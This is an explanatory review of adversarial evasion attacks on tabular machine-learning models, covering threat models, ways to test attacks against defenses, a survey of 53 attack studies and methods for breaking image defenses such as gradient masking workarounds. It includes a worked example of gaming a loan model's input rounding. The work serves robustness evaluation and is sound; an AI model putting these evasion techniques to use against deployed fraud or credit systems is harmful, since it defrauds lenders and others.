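# Are attacks on tabular models tested against defenses? Defense awareness in adversarial evaluation

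## Attacks on tabular models, and four ways to test them against a defense

Tabular models are machine-learning models that predict from a row of named features, such as income, loan term or packet count. Banks use them to score credit and catch card fraud, hospitals to judge a patient's risk, and security teams to detect hostile network traffic. Many are ensembles of decision trees, though neural networks built for tables have recently become competitive.

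An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that the model gives a wrong output, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Early research mostly studied these attacks on images, where a pixel change too small for a person to notice can change the model's answer. Models that use tabular data have a similar weakness. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraud detector that would pass a fraudulent transaction if its amount went from 100 euros to 101.

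A bank may well defend its model, and an attack that works on the undefended model may fail against the defended one. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the term defense awareness for whether an attack takes account of its target's defenses. An attack can do this in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

### A loan application

Researchers often use loan records published by Lending Club, an American lending company, as a test case. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) reduced the records to 47 features and trained models to predict, when a borrower applied, whether they would repay. About one loan in five ended in default.

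An invented loan applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 12 percent a year, which comes to $332.14 a month. She reports an income of $48,200 and has two late payments on file at a credit bureau. The model estimates her default risk at 0.53, above the lender's cut-off of 0.50, so the lender turns her down. Suppose this is the right decision because she would default. She then applies again for $9,800, with a reported income of $48,450 and an installment of $325.50. The estimate falls to 0.49, and the lender approves the loan.

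Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Here she wants her application accepted. She might have full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) or see only its outputs (a black-box attack). For loan data, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) limits changes to the fields that borrowers report themselves. A borrower can influence the amount, income, purpose or term, but cannot edit the credit bureau's records or the lender's internal fields. In this example, the attacker's budget allows her to change each number by at most 5 percent.

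The formal definition puts these pieces together. Write x for the original row, y for its correct label, H for the classifier, δ for the change, ε for the budget and Ω for the set of rules that a real row obeys. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the budget;
- x + δ satisfies every rule in Ω;
- H(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model gets the row wrong.

Researchers usually scale each column to a common range and measure ‖δ‖ either as the largest change in any one column or as the straight-line distance over all of them. Simonetto and colleagues scaled every column from 0 to 1 and allowed a straight-line distance of up to 0.2 on the loan data. An attacker could change one column by a fifth of its range or make smaller changes to many columns. It is hard to say how much money those changes would cost anyone. Zeng and colleagues concede the same about their own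 limit, which they call a stress test and not a model of the attacker's costs.

The definition also assumes that y stays the same. That seems safe enough for $200 off a loan, but it is less safe in general. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one column but changes the whole case, so a model would be right to change its answer.

### Rules that a real row obeys

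An attacker cannot change some features. Simonetto and colleagues count 19 of these in the loan data, all controlled by the lender. Other features have a type and a range. For example, an income cannot be negative, and the loan term must be one that the lender offers. Models often receive a category such as the term as one-hot columns, where one column is 1 and the rest are 0, so a row with 0.9 under "36 months" and 0.1 under "60 months" does not describe a possible loan. For card data, Zeng and colleagues give the similar example of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

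Then there are relations between columns. In the loan data the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T determine the installment I:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

With L = 10,000, R = 0.01 and T = 36, this gives the $332.14 above. The loan data has ten relations between columns, seven of them nonlinear. An applicant who lowers the amount has to lower the installment to match, or a simple check will reject the application before it reaches the model.

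Images have almost no such rules. A pixel may take any value from 0 to 255 regardless of its neighbors' values, so attacks designed for images have no way to enforce rules between inputs or limit an input to certain values. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard image attack, calculates how a small change in each input would affect the model's loss, its measure of error. It moves every input a step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. On the loan row, it might lower the amount and raise the installment in the same step, and it could leave the term at nine-tenths of one option and a tenth of another. Unless the tester freezes that column, it could also change two late payments to 1.9.

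Simonetto and colleagues tested attacks on a neural network using 4,000 loans from the default class. PGD flipped the network's answer on 22.20 percent of them, but none of the altered rows was valid. Repairing the rows afterwards with a mathematical solver gave valid rows within the budget for 2.43 percent of the loans, and the network classified all of those correctly. These results made the network look safer than it was. MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that treats validity as one of its goals from the start, fooled the same network with valid rows on 97.48 percent of the loans.

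### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, and robust accuracy (RA) is the model's accuracy on inputs after the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues define both over the adversarial examples that the attack generates:

ASR = N_misclassified / N_total and RA = N_correct / N_total

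Robust accuracy (RA) equals 1 − attack success rate (ASR) only if the attack starts exclusively from inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Many results don't meet that condition. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) doesn't attack rows that the model already misclassifies, but still counts them as errors. One of its loan networks had an accuracy of 68.3 percent both before and after an older gradient attack. Subtracting from 100 would give that attack a success rate of 31.7 percent, even though it had no measurable effect.

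They also count an invalid row as correctly classified. This is fair because a lender's form would presumably reject the row, but it means a high score can come from either a weak attack or a robust model. PGD's results on the loan data are easy to misread for this reason.

### The defenses

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data so the model learns to classify them correctly. Input validation rejects or corrects odd values before they reach the model. Zeng and colleagues test a version that clips any number more than three standard deviations from the training average. A detector is a second model or rule that flags rows as probably adversarial.

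Added constraint features are extra columns that the defender computes from existing ones. Simonetto and colleagues add columns that equal 1 when exactly one of two chosen features is at or above its average, so an attacker who changes those features may have to update the added columns too. Robust trees are decision trees whose training algorithm chooses splits for accuracy under the worst allowed change to the input, not just on clean data.

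### Four tests of one defense

Suppose the lender adds crude input validation. The system rounds the amount to the nearest $500 and the income to the nearest $1,000, then recalculates the installment before running the model. The 5 percent budget still applies.

An **undefended test** runs the attack only on the model without the rounding. The attack succeeds with the $9,800 application. The tester can claim that this model is vulnerable to an applicant who can adjust her loan amount and income, but hasn't learned whether the lender's actual system is vulnerable.

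A **replayed test** feeds the adversarial examples from the undefended model, unchanged, to the defended one. The defense rounds $9,800 to $10,000 and $48,450 to $48,000, so the model receives the same numbers as it would from the honest application, and the lender turns the applicant down. This shows that rounding stops this application, which she prepared without knowing about the rounding. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying this threat model.

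When a replayed test succeeds, though, it is very informative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that a detector of adversarial images missed high-confidence examples from an attacker who did not know the detector existed, which left little reason to try a more sophisticated attack.

A **re-run test** runs the unchanged attack algorithm again, this time against the defended system. PGD, for example, fails when it starts from the original row. Because of the rounding, a dollar more or less doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the row, and the lender turns her down again. This is gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the model gives it no useful gradient, even though adversarial examples exist. The result shows only that this algorithm, with these settings, fails on this system. An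 evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, would probably find a large enough change by trial and error.

Re-run tests with a strong attack can show that defenses are much less robust than reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack. They ran it on 49 image models from published defense papers, without adapting it to any particular defense. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

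An **adaptive test** redesigns the attack with knowledge of the defense. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should build the attack after the defense is fully specified, limited only by the threat model. An applicant who knows about the rounding won't bother with small adjustments. She asks for $9,500, exactly 5 percent less, which makes the installment $315.54, and reports an income of $48,600, which rounds up to $49,000. The defended system's estimate is 0.48, and she gets the loan. The tester can now claim that the rounding fails as a defense within this budget.

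If the redesigned attack had failed, the claim would be that the defense survived one serious attempt, and the strength of that claim would depend on how serious the attempt was. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests by their own authors. A common fault in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one, which is closer to a re-run test than an adaptive one.

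A redesigned attack must still follow the original threat model. Deleting the two late payments from the credit bureau's file might also defeat the rounding, but the threat model rules that out, so it would not count as breaking the defense.

### "It succeeds" and "it holds"

One valid row that flips the model's answer is enough to show that an attack can succeed, and the success rate measures how often the attack finds such a row. To show that a defense holds, an evaluation has to rule out every answer-flipping change in the allowed set, including changes that no existing algorithm would find. Athalye and colleagues describe this asymmetry between showing that a defense can be bypassed and showing that no attack can succeed.

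The same point in symbols: let RA* be the share of rows for which H(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ. Any particular attack A tries only some of those changes, so

RA* ≤ RA_A

for every A that respects the threat model. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one. On the single loan row above, re-running PGD put robust accuracy at 100 percent. The true figure was zero. To get a bound from below takes a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to an input alters the model's output.

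Which of the four tests an author needs therefore depends on the claim. A replayed or re-run test is enough to show that an attack threatens a defended lender, if the attack succeeds. Neither test provides much evidence that a defense works, and an undefended test can't support either claim. To show that a defense works, an author needs an adaptive attack that fails, and even that is evidence rather than proof.

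### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use the word "adaptive" in two senses. Carlini and colleagues take theirs from computer security, where an adaptive attacker adapts to what the defender has done. In the title *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the word describes an optimizer that adjusts itself. CAPGD, the gradient-based part of that attack, starts with a large step and halves it at set checkpoints if the loss has not been rising often enough or has stalled. Simonetto and colleagues took this rule from Croce and Hein. Its appeal is that it avoids manual tuning, but nobody redesigns the attack when the target changes.

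This kind of adaptation doesn't help against the rounding lender, because a zero gradient multiplied by any step size is still zero. When Simonetto and colleagues run their attack on adversarially trained networks, they are carrying out a re-run test, even though the attack is called adaptive.

This usage is widespread in work on images too. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents an attack that sets its starting directions and number of iterations automatically. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the step size in Croce and Hein's method as "adaptively updated". A literature search for "adaptive" would therefore overcount tests adapted to a defense, perhaps badly. It is safer to check whether the tester changed the attack because of the defense.

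## What a review of 53 attack studies found

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that propose attacks on tabular models and recorded whether the researchers tested each attack against any defense. This is a looser standard than checking whether they adapted the attack to the defense. Nineteen studies tested against a defense, 15 only mentioned defenses, often as future work, and the other 19 did neither.

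### How they chose the studies

A search of four academic databases in late February and early March 2025 for papers that contained "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example" returned 853 papers. Screening the titles, abstracts and full texts left 22. Following citations to and from those 22 and looking through the first 100 results on Google Scholar added another 31.

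More than half of the final set therefore came from outside the main search. The main search may have missed these papers because of their vocabulary. For example, a paper on network intrusion can describe an attack on a table of traffic features without using the words "tabular data".

Dyrmishi and colleagues included only papers that proposed a new attack. They excluded papers that mainly concerned defenses, papers that measured robustness with existing attacks, attacks that made purely random changes, and attacks on the raw data before it becomes a row of features. The first two exclusions matter because those papers are the most likely to contain a defended model. For example, *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses an existing attack, A2PM, to train intrusion detectors adversarially, and then runs the full attack on each model for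 up to 15 rounds. It tests a defense but wouldn't qualify because it proposes no new attack.

The count therefore describes only how people who invent attacks treat defenses. Defenses are presumably included in a larger share of all research on tabular robustness.

### Eight criteria and three labels

Defense awareness is one of eight practical criteria in the review. For each study, the review marks a criterion as "considered" if the researchers addressed it in their design or experiments, "acknowledged" if they only noted its importance, and "not considered" otherwise.

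| Criterion | What earns "considered" | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Measuring how often the attack succeeds | 53 |
| Feasibility | Enforcing rules that a real row obeys | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Using several datasets, or justifying the choice | 30 |
| Defense awareness | Testing against one or more defenses | 19 |
| Efficiency | Measuring or reducing running time or queries | 18 |
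| Transferability | Trying the examples on another model | 15 |
| Plausibility | Checking that a changed row looks believable | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | Checking that the row keeps its meaning | 6 |

In the review's tables, which list every study, 10 of the 19 studies that focus on cybersecurity tested a defense, compared with 6 of the 24 that present a general-purpose attack. Testing against defenses has also become more common, with 6 of the 25 studies that first appeared by 2021 including a defense, compared with 13 of the 28 since then. These numbers are small, and the tables give two different dates for one of the papers, but using either date would not change the comparison much.

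### Why 19 is a ceiling

In their definition of defense awareness, Dyrmishi and colleagues call for "adaptive attacks that consider the specific defenses in place". But they give the label to any study that tests against any defense, so a replayed test counts as much as an adaptive one. If the labels are right, at most 19 of the 53 studies contain an adaptive test, and the real number could be far lower.

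Eighteen of the 19 studies used some form of adversarial training. Fifteen tried a single defense and four tried several. Two used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trains for accuracy on clean rows and, separately, for outputs that stay stable when a row changes. Adv-Bot built a detector, and another study added constraint features. For any defense other than adversarial training, the evidence in this set comes from one or two studies.

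What the tests looked like is easier to see in the papers themselves.

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) attacked a neural network that flags malicious web domains. The network used 89 features from the web traffic logs of a company with over 100,000 machines, and the attacker could change 31 of them, such as the number of connections or bytes sent. Many of these features depend on each other. For example, if the number of connections goes up, the average per machine must go up too. The attack finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the features that depend on it.

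When limited to a straight-line distance of 20, the attack succeeded on 98.3 percent of 412 malicious domains that the network had originally detected. After Chernikova and Oprea trained the network adversarially, using the same attack at the same distance, the attack's success rate fell to 16.5 percent.

This is a re-run test, reported in one paragraph and a graph. The paper also has a second version of the attack, with a different objective, which reached 79 percent on the undefended network, but it gives no results for that version on the defended network. Chernikova and Oprea call adversarial training a "promising direction", which seems about right given how little evidence there is.

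Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) introduced A2PM, the attack used in the intrusion benchmark above, in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. It learns the range of each numerical feature and which categories occur together, and changes rows only within those limits. For adversarial training, they added one changed row to the training data for every malicious row. They then ran A2PM for up to 50 rounds against neural networks and random forests (ensembles of decision trees that vote) trained with and without the added rows.

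On data from an office network, the undefended neural network and the undefended forest both started above 99 percent accuracy. A single round of attacks aimed at making malicious traffic look benign cut the neural network's accuracy by about 15 points and the forest's by about 33. The adversarially trained forest had the same accuracy, 99.91 percent, at the start and after the last round.

The attack made no difference in 50 rounds, and this result is hard to interpret. The forest may be robust to any realistic change of this size, or it may have learned to recognize the particular changes that A2PM makes. A redesigned attack could help distinguish these explanations, perhaps by using the share of trees that vote "malicious" to guide each change. Vitorino and colleagues ran only A2PM against these models, so theirs is also a re-run test.

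*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, whose re-run test came up earlier, is also among the 19, so all three papers are in that group. FENCE and A2PM each tested the defense with the same attack that had generated its training examples, so the results show how well a model resists the kind of change it trained on. The researchers had little reason to try other attacks, because a large drop in the success rate makes their own attack look useful for hardening models.

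The review doesn't give enough detail to classify the tests in some other studies. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso look for the cheapest series of changes that flips a model's answer, and Xu and colleagues attack categorical features. Dyrmishi and colleagues label both as considering defenses, and note that Xu and colleagues used TRADES. They don't record whether either team redesigned its attack for the defended model, so the tests could be replayed, re-run or adaptive. Excluding the three re-run tests, at most 16 of the 53 studies could include an adaptive test, if the remaining labels are correct.

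### A defense paper with the wrong label

Dyrmishi and colleagues appear to have mislabeled at least one paper. They mark *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) as not considering defenses, but it proposes a form of adversarial training for tabular data, tests it on malware, credit and spam data, and derives certificates for it.

Standard adversarial training gives every feature the same budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Erdemir and colleagues use ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ε, where W is a matrix of weights. The weights can allow larger changes to features that matter more to the prediction, or favor changes that follow the correlations in real data.

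This paper qualifies under the plain wording of the review's criterion, which would make the split 20, 15 and 18. The label can be defended if the criterion applies only to the listed attack, though its wording doesn't make that distinction. The listed attack is a weighted version of PGD, which Erdemir and colleagues use to train and certify their networks. They test the networks with attacks from other papers, so on this reading they never tested the listed attack against a defense. One could also argue that the paper should have been excluded as mainly about a defense, which would leave 19 out of 52. Neither correction changes the overall share by more than about two percentage points.

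The paper's malware results show how much a replayed test depends on which network the examples were made to evade. Erdemir and colleagues altered Windows malware files using attacks that had done well in a 2019 evasion contest. They made one set of 1,000 files to evade an undefended network and another 1,000 to evade an adversarially trained one, then tested both sets on a range of other networks.

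A network with standard training let through 832 files from the first set and 337 from the second. A network with ordinary adversarial training at an average distortion of 11 let through 177 from the first set and 278 from the second. A tester who replayed only the first set would conclude that this defense stops 82 percent of attacks, but it stops only 72 percent of the second set. The paper reports an average of 89 percent for this network across six sets of files, three of which contain malware that was simply padded with a constant value or with text from a license agreement.

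The reversal appears only with stronger adversarial training. At the two smallest distortions, the first set was still more successful. Neither set targeted the network under test, so even 72 percent may be too high.

For the spam data, Erdemir and colleagues used certificates to prove that no perturbation within a uniform budget of 0.3 would change the model's answer for about 35 percent of 1,000 spammers after ordinary adversarial training, and about 43 percent after their weighted version. These lower bounds hold only for that budget, but they are stronger evidence than the re-run tests in FENCE and A2PM, which received the better label.

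### Why so few attacks face a defense

Dyrmishi and colleagues offer several explanations, mostly as conjectures. One is that researchers now need a high success rate to get published. All 53 studies report how well their attack works, but attack papers would do that anyway, so this is weak evidence of what journals and conferences demand. The explanation is still plausible, because an attack nearly always scores highest on an undefended model, which gives researchers who compete on success rate a reason to leave defenses out. In FENCE, the success rate was 98.3 percent without a defense and 16.5 percent with one.

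Another possible explanation is that researchers spend their effort on feature constraints, which leaves less time for defenses. Dyrmishi and colleagues think the attention to feasibility comes from the demands of leading security conferences and the difficulty of tabular data. Meeting the constraints takes considerable work. When Chernikova and Oprea ran a standard image attack and repaired the rows afterwards, they got successful examples for only 2 of 412 domains.

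But the review's tables don't show a trade-off between enforcing constraints and testing defenses. Of the 44 studies that enforced constraints, 16 (36 percent) tested a defense, compared with 3 of the 9 (33 percent) that didn't enforce them. Enforcing constraints may still take time that researchers would need to redesign an attack, but these labels can't be used to check that.

The review also suggests that unsuitable benchmarks and the need for resource-intensive or complex methods may discourage testing against defenses. There is decent evidence that benchmarks are a problem. The 53 studies used 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one study. Image researchers can run a new attack on dozens of published defenses, as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack. Researchers on tables have TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, which Dyrmishi and colleagues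 welcome but consider limited in scope. More benchmarks would probably lead to more re-run tests, but adaptive tests would still require somebody to study each defense and change the attack.

Computing time explains limited defense testing in some studies better than in others. Adversarial training in FENCE took 11 passes through the data at about seven hours each, or roughly 77 hours for one defended network. A2PM generates ten examples in 1.7 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, but its evaluation still went no further than a re-run test. Researchers' own time may be scarcer than computing time.

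The 53 papers appeared in 46 venues, which Dyrmishi and colleagues connect with a lack of interaction between studies. They describe a series of similar attacks based on generative networks whose inventors rarely compare them with one another. Scattered publication might also keep researchers from testing defenses, but the review has no direct evidence for this. The higher rate among cybersecurity studies would fit that explanation, since people in that field are more used to thinking about an opponent who responds.

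Only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review have public code. (Its discussion section says that 21 attacks lack code, but its tables list 21 that have it, and *The Forgotten Domain*, a summary on the lead author's website, also puts the share with code at about a third.) Missing code makes it harder to test a new defense against existing attacks. It does less to explain why a new attack isn't tested against defenses, because the researchers already have their own attack code. They need code for defenses, and the review doesn't count how much of that is available.

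### The case for undefended tests

Testing an attack on an undefended model is sometimes the right choice. In 2019, Ballet and colleagues published LowProFool, which Dyrmishi and colleagues describe as the first attack on tabular data in general. Ballet and colleagues didn't consider defenses, but the open question at the time was whether small changes to data such as a credit record could fool a model at all, and an undefended model is enough to answer that.

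Results on undefended models are also needed for comparison. FENCE's 16.5 percent success rate against a defended model would be nearly meaningless without the 98.3 percent against an undefended one, because a poor attack fails whether or not the model is defended.

Some organizations presumably run models without a defense, and for them the undefended test is realistic. How much this matters depends on how many do, and there seems to be little data on that. *The Forgotten Domain* describes input validation, adversarial training and monitoring as common in practice, but gives no figures. Input validation surely is common, since most online forms reject a negative income. It is less obvious that many banks train their credit models on adversarial examples.

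The same summary also says that most attacks are tested on only one dataset and against undefended models. In the review, 34 of the 53 studies did test no defense, but only 12 used a single dataset, so the claim about datasets doesn't match the review.

Testing an attack only on undefended models becomes harder to justify as attacks accumulate. After 61 attacks, hardly anyone doubts that tabular models are vulnerable. Another success against an undefended model can still show that a method is faster or obeys more rules, but it adds little evidence about whether a defended system is at risk.

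### AURORA

The review's search ended in March 2025, so it can't show whether researchers have changed their habits since. *FraudBench* (Zeng and colleagues) tests defenses, but *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) does not. These two papers are not a random sample of recent work and are too few to show a trend. The second still deserves a closer look because it presents AURORA, a general tool for measuring robustness, and others may adopt its testing method.

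AURORA runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 − (S + M + D) / 3

Here S is the success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, M is the share of rows for which the model's prediction changes, and D is the relative loss of accuracy, all in percent. The tool reduces S and M when the changed rows are invalid or too far from the originals. It reports one score based on the average over all attacks and a worst-case score based on the strongest attack for each aim.

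Silva and colleagues tried it on CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, which they had trained to detect network intrusions from four features. On 1,000 test rows, the model was right 99.3 percent of the time. A2PM brought that down to 11.3 percent in less than a fifth of a second. The worst-case score was

100 − (84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62) / 3 ≈ 13,

which AURORA classes as "not robust". The average score was 65, or "robust".

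Part of the gap comes from Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), an attack that estimates a gradient by making tiny changes to the input and comparing the outputs. ZOO found no adversarial examples, probably because the output of a tree ensemble stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold. The same gradient masking stopped PGD at the rounding lender. ZOO's failure still raises the model's average. Without ZOO, the published figures average about 54, which is only "moderately robust" on AURORA's scale.

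Silva and colleagues also ran the original versions of the image attacks, which do not enforce the table's rules. One put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Because AURORA discounts invalid rows, the same model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case against these attacks. Silva and colleagues warn that the wrong attacks can make a model look safe.

All of AURORA's results come from undefended models, even though two of its four developers, Vitorino and Praça, had reported four years earlier that adversarial training kept a random forest at 99.91 percent accuracy under the A2PM attack. An adversarially trained CatBoost model would have been an obvious next test.

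Users could do this themselves, since four of AURORA's five attacks need only the model's outputs. They would be rerunning a fixed set of attacks, so if the score went up, they would still have to find out whether the defended model had become more robust or more of the attacks had failed the way ZOO did.

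## What an adaptive test requires: lessons from broken image defenses

Image-classification researchers began to insist on adaptive tests because so many defenses published without them had failed. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no image defenses had an adaptive test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Many of the defenses still failed, because it is easy to mistake a poor adaptive test for a good one.

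### Gradient masking in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, and none offered a certificate. Seven defenses relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's threat model.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three causes of gradient masking. Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or a numerical instability that corrupts the gradient. Others change the input randomly, so the gradient differs each time it is computed. A third group runs such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

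Five of the seven ended with robust accuracy of 5 percent or less. The two defenses without masking both used adversarial training. One of them, from Madry and colleagues, kept 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The new attacks did not contradict the claims made for this defense. That record is probably one reason nearly all the tabular studies that tested a defense used adversarial training.

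### Two of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses for variety from three leading conferences, and broke them without new techniques. Twelve of the teams that built the defenses replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, by Xiao and colleagues. In each layer of a neural network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, which makes the network's answer jump. The gradient at one point therefore can't be used to predict the answer past the next jump. Xiao and colleagues designed it this way to stop gradient attacks.

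On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 out of 255, they reported robust accuracy of 13.1 percent for the defense alone and 50.0 percent when combined with adversarial training. Their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. Their black-box attack replayed adversarial examples made against a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even the best replayed examples usually work less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50 percent robust accuracy.

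Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss very close to a clean image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. So instead of using the gradient at a single point, they averaged it at each step over 20,000 random points around the image, spread about as widely as the perturbation budget. Averaging smooths out the jumps and shows where the loss rises across the neighborhood. After 100 steps of this new attack, robust accuracy was 0 percent for the defense alone and 0.16 percent for the defense with adversarial training.

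A network of the same type keeps more than 40 percent accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made it less robust. The attack used in training probably couldn't find strong adversarial examples either, so the network never learned to resist them.

Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen, has no obvious way of hiding the gradient. Pang and colleagues trained several networks together to spread their remaining confidence over different wrong answers, so that a change that fooled one would be less likely to fool the others. They reported robust accuracy of 48.4 percent on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 1 percent of its range.

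Their evaluation used many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of each other. Each took ten steps, and each step was a tenth of the budget. Ten steps like that can only just reach the edge of the budget, and only if they all go the same way. Tramèr and colleagues were also suspicious because the ensemble had beaten a leading adversarially trained network at a larger budget. They started from the authors' own code and made these changes, each on top of the last:

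| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| A few more attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble gets wrong, then moves back toward the original. Nothing in the table is specific to ensembles, so the whole thing could be called a re-run test with better settings. The distinction between a re-run test and an adaptive test is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. Here it was enough to tune the settings to the target, which is the kind of adaptation that takes the least effort.

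Weaker protocols are still in use. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports 65.6 percent robust accuracy for a method that cleans images before classification, but the figure comes from a replayed test, with adversarial examples made against a fixed classifier without the cleaning step. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compares attackers with and without knowledge of the defense, on 60 pages that an AI agent has to read. With JPEG compression as the defense, accuracy was 40.0 percent when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3 percent when the attacker did.

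### Fix the threat model and find what the defense depends on

An adaptive test starts with a written threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment could contradict a defense's claims or a trivial experiment would. They also say that the attacker should know how the defense works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. As in cryptography, the defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet these conditions, but an attacker can discover a fixed random number added to every output by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

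For a table, the threat model also has to specify which columns attackers can edit, which rules a row must obey and how many tries they get. It should define which errors count as successful attacks, since a fraudster gains nothing when the model flags an honest payment. The measure of change may also need to differ. Carlini and colleagues suggest that for yes-or-no features, counting the changed features can be better than measuring the largest change.

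Next, the tester works out which part of the defense provides the protection. Tramèr and colleagues read the source code as well as the papers. One defense combined three networks and added up four scores for each class, but only one score varied much between classes. Attacking that score alone brought the defense's accuracy below 5 percent.

Another good approach is to remove parts of the defense and attack what remains. If an attack succeeds only after a part is removed, as with the lender's rounding, that part provides the protection.

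### Write an objective that covers the whole system

An attack should optimize a number that reflects success against the entire defended system. If p is a step that processes the input and f is the classifier, the attack should choose the perturbation δ to raise the loss of f(p(x + δ)), not of f(x + δ).

One of the thirteen papers proposed compressing images of handwritten digits before classifying them. It claimed over 75 percent accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but the test was flawed because it used adversarial examples made against the classifier alone and then compressed. Tramèr and colleagues added the compression to the objective of an existing attack and changed nothing else. The attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

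If the system includes a detector, the attack's objective also has to include evading it. A good objective rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Otherwise the attack uses its budget on changes that don't help.

### Replace steps that have no gradient

Compression of that kind has a gradient, but rounding doesn't have a useful one. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real step when they compute the model's output and substituting a smooth function when they compute the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, the substitute can simply be "no change":

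∇f(p(x)) at the row x₀ ≈ ∇f(x) at the row p(x₀)

Suppose PGD changes the loan amount by $50 per step at the lender that rounds its inputs. The first steps still round to $10,000, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD stops. The substitute uses the undefended model's gradient at $10,000, which shows that a smaller loan lowers the risk estimate, so PGD continues. After six steps it reaches $9,700, which rounds to $9,500. In the same way, it raises the income past $48,500, so it rounds to $49,000. The model then receives the row it scored at 0.48, and the lender approves the loan.

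The attack has to use the real rounding when it computes the output. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute for both the output and the gradient worked far less well, or not at all. Tramèr and colleagues add that the method suits only steps that are already almost smooth. Rounding to the nearest $500 changes an amount by at most $250, so the method probably suits it.

### Average over randomness

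Some defenses change the input at random before classifying it, and an attack tuned to one random draw may fail on the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws at every step. If t is the random change,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. An attack that ignored the randomness left it with 35 percent robust accuracy. An attack that averaged over 40 random deletions per step cut that to 15 percent.

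An attack on a randomized defense can be stronger if it averages over the randomness at each step instead of averaging the results of separate attacks. Mixup Inference, which blends each image with other randomly chosen images, ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished changes, which left robust accuracy at roughly 57 percent. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, so that each step used a gradient averaged over several blends. Robust accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, barely above the 42.5 percent of the same network without the defense. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes the same problem in defenses that clean images with diffusion models, and recommends at least 50 random draws.

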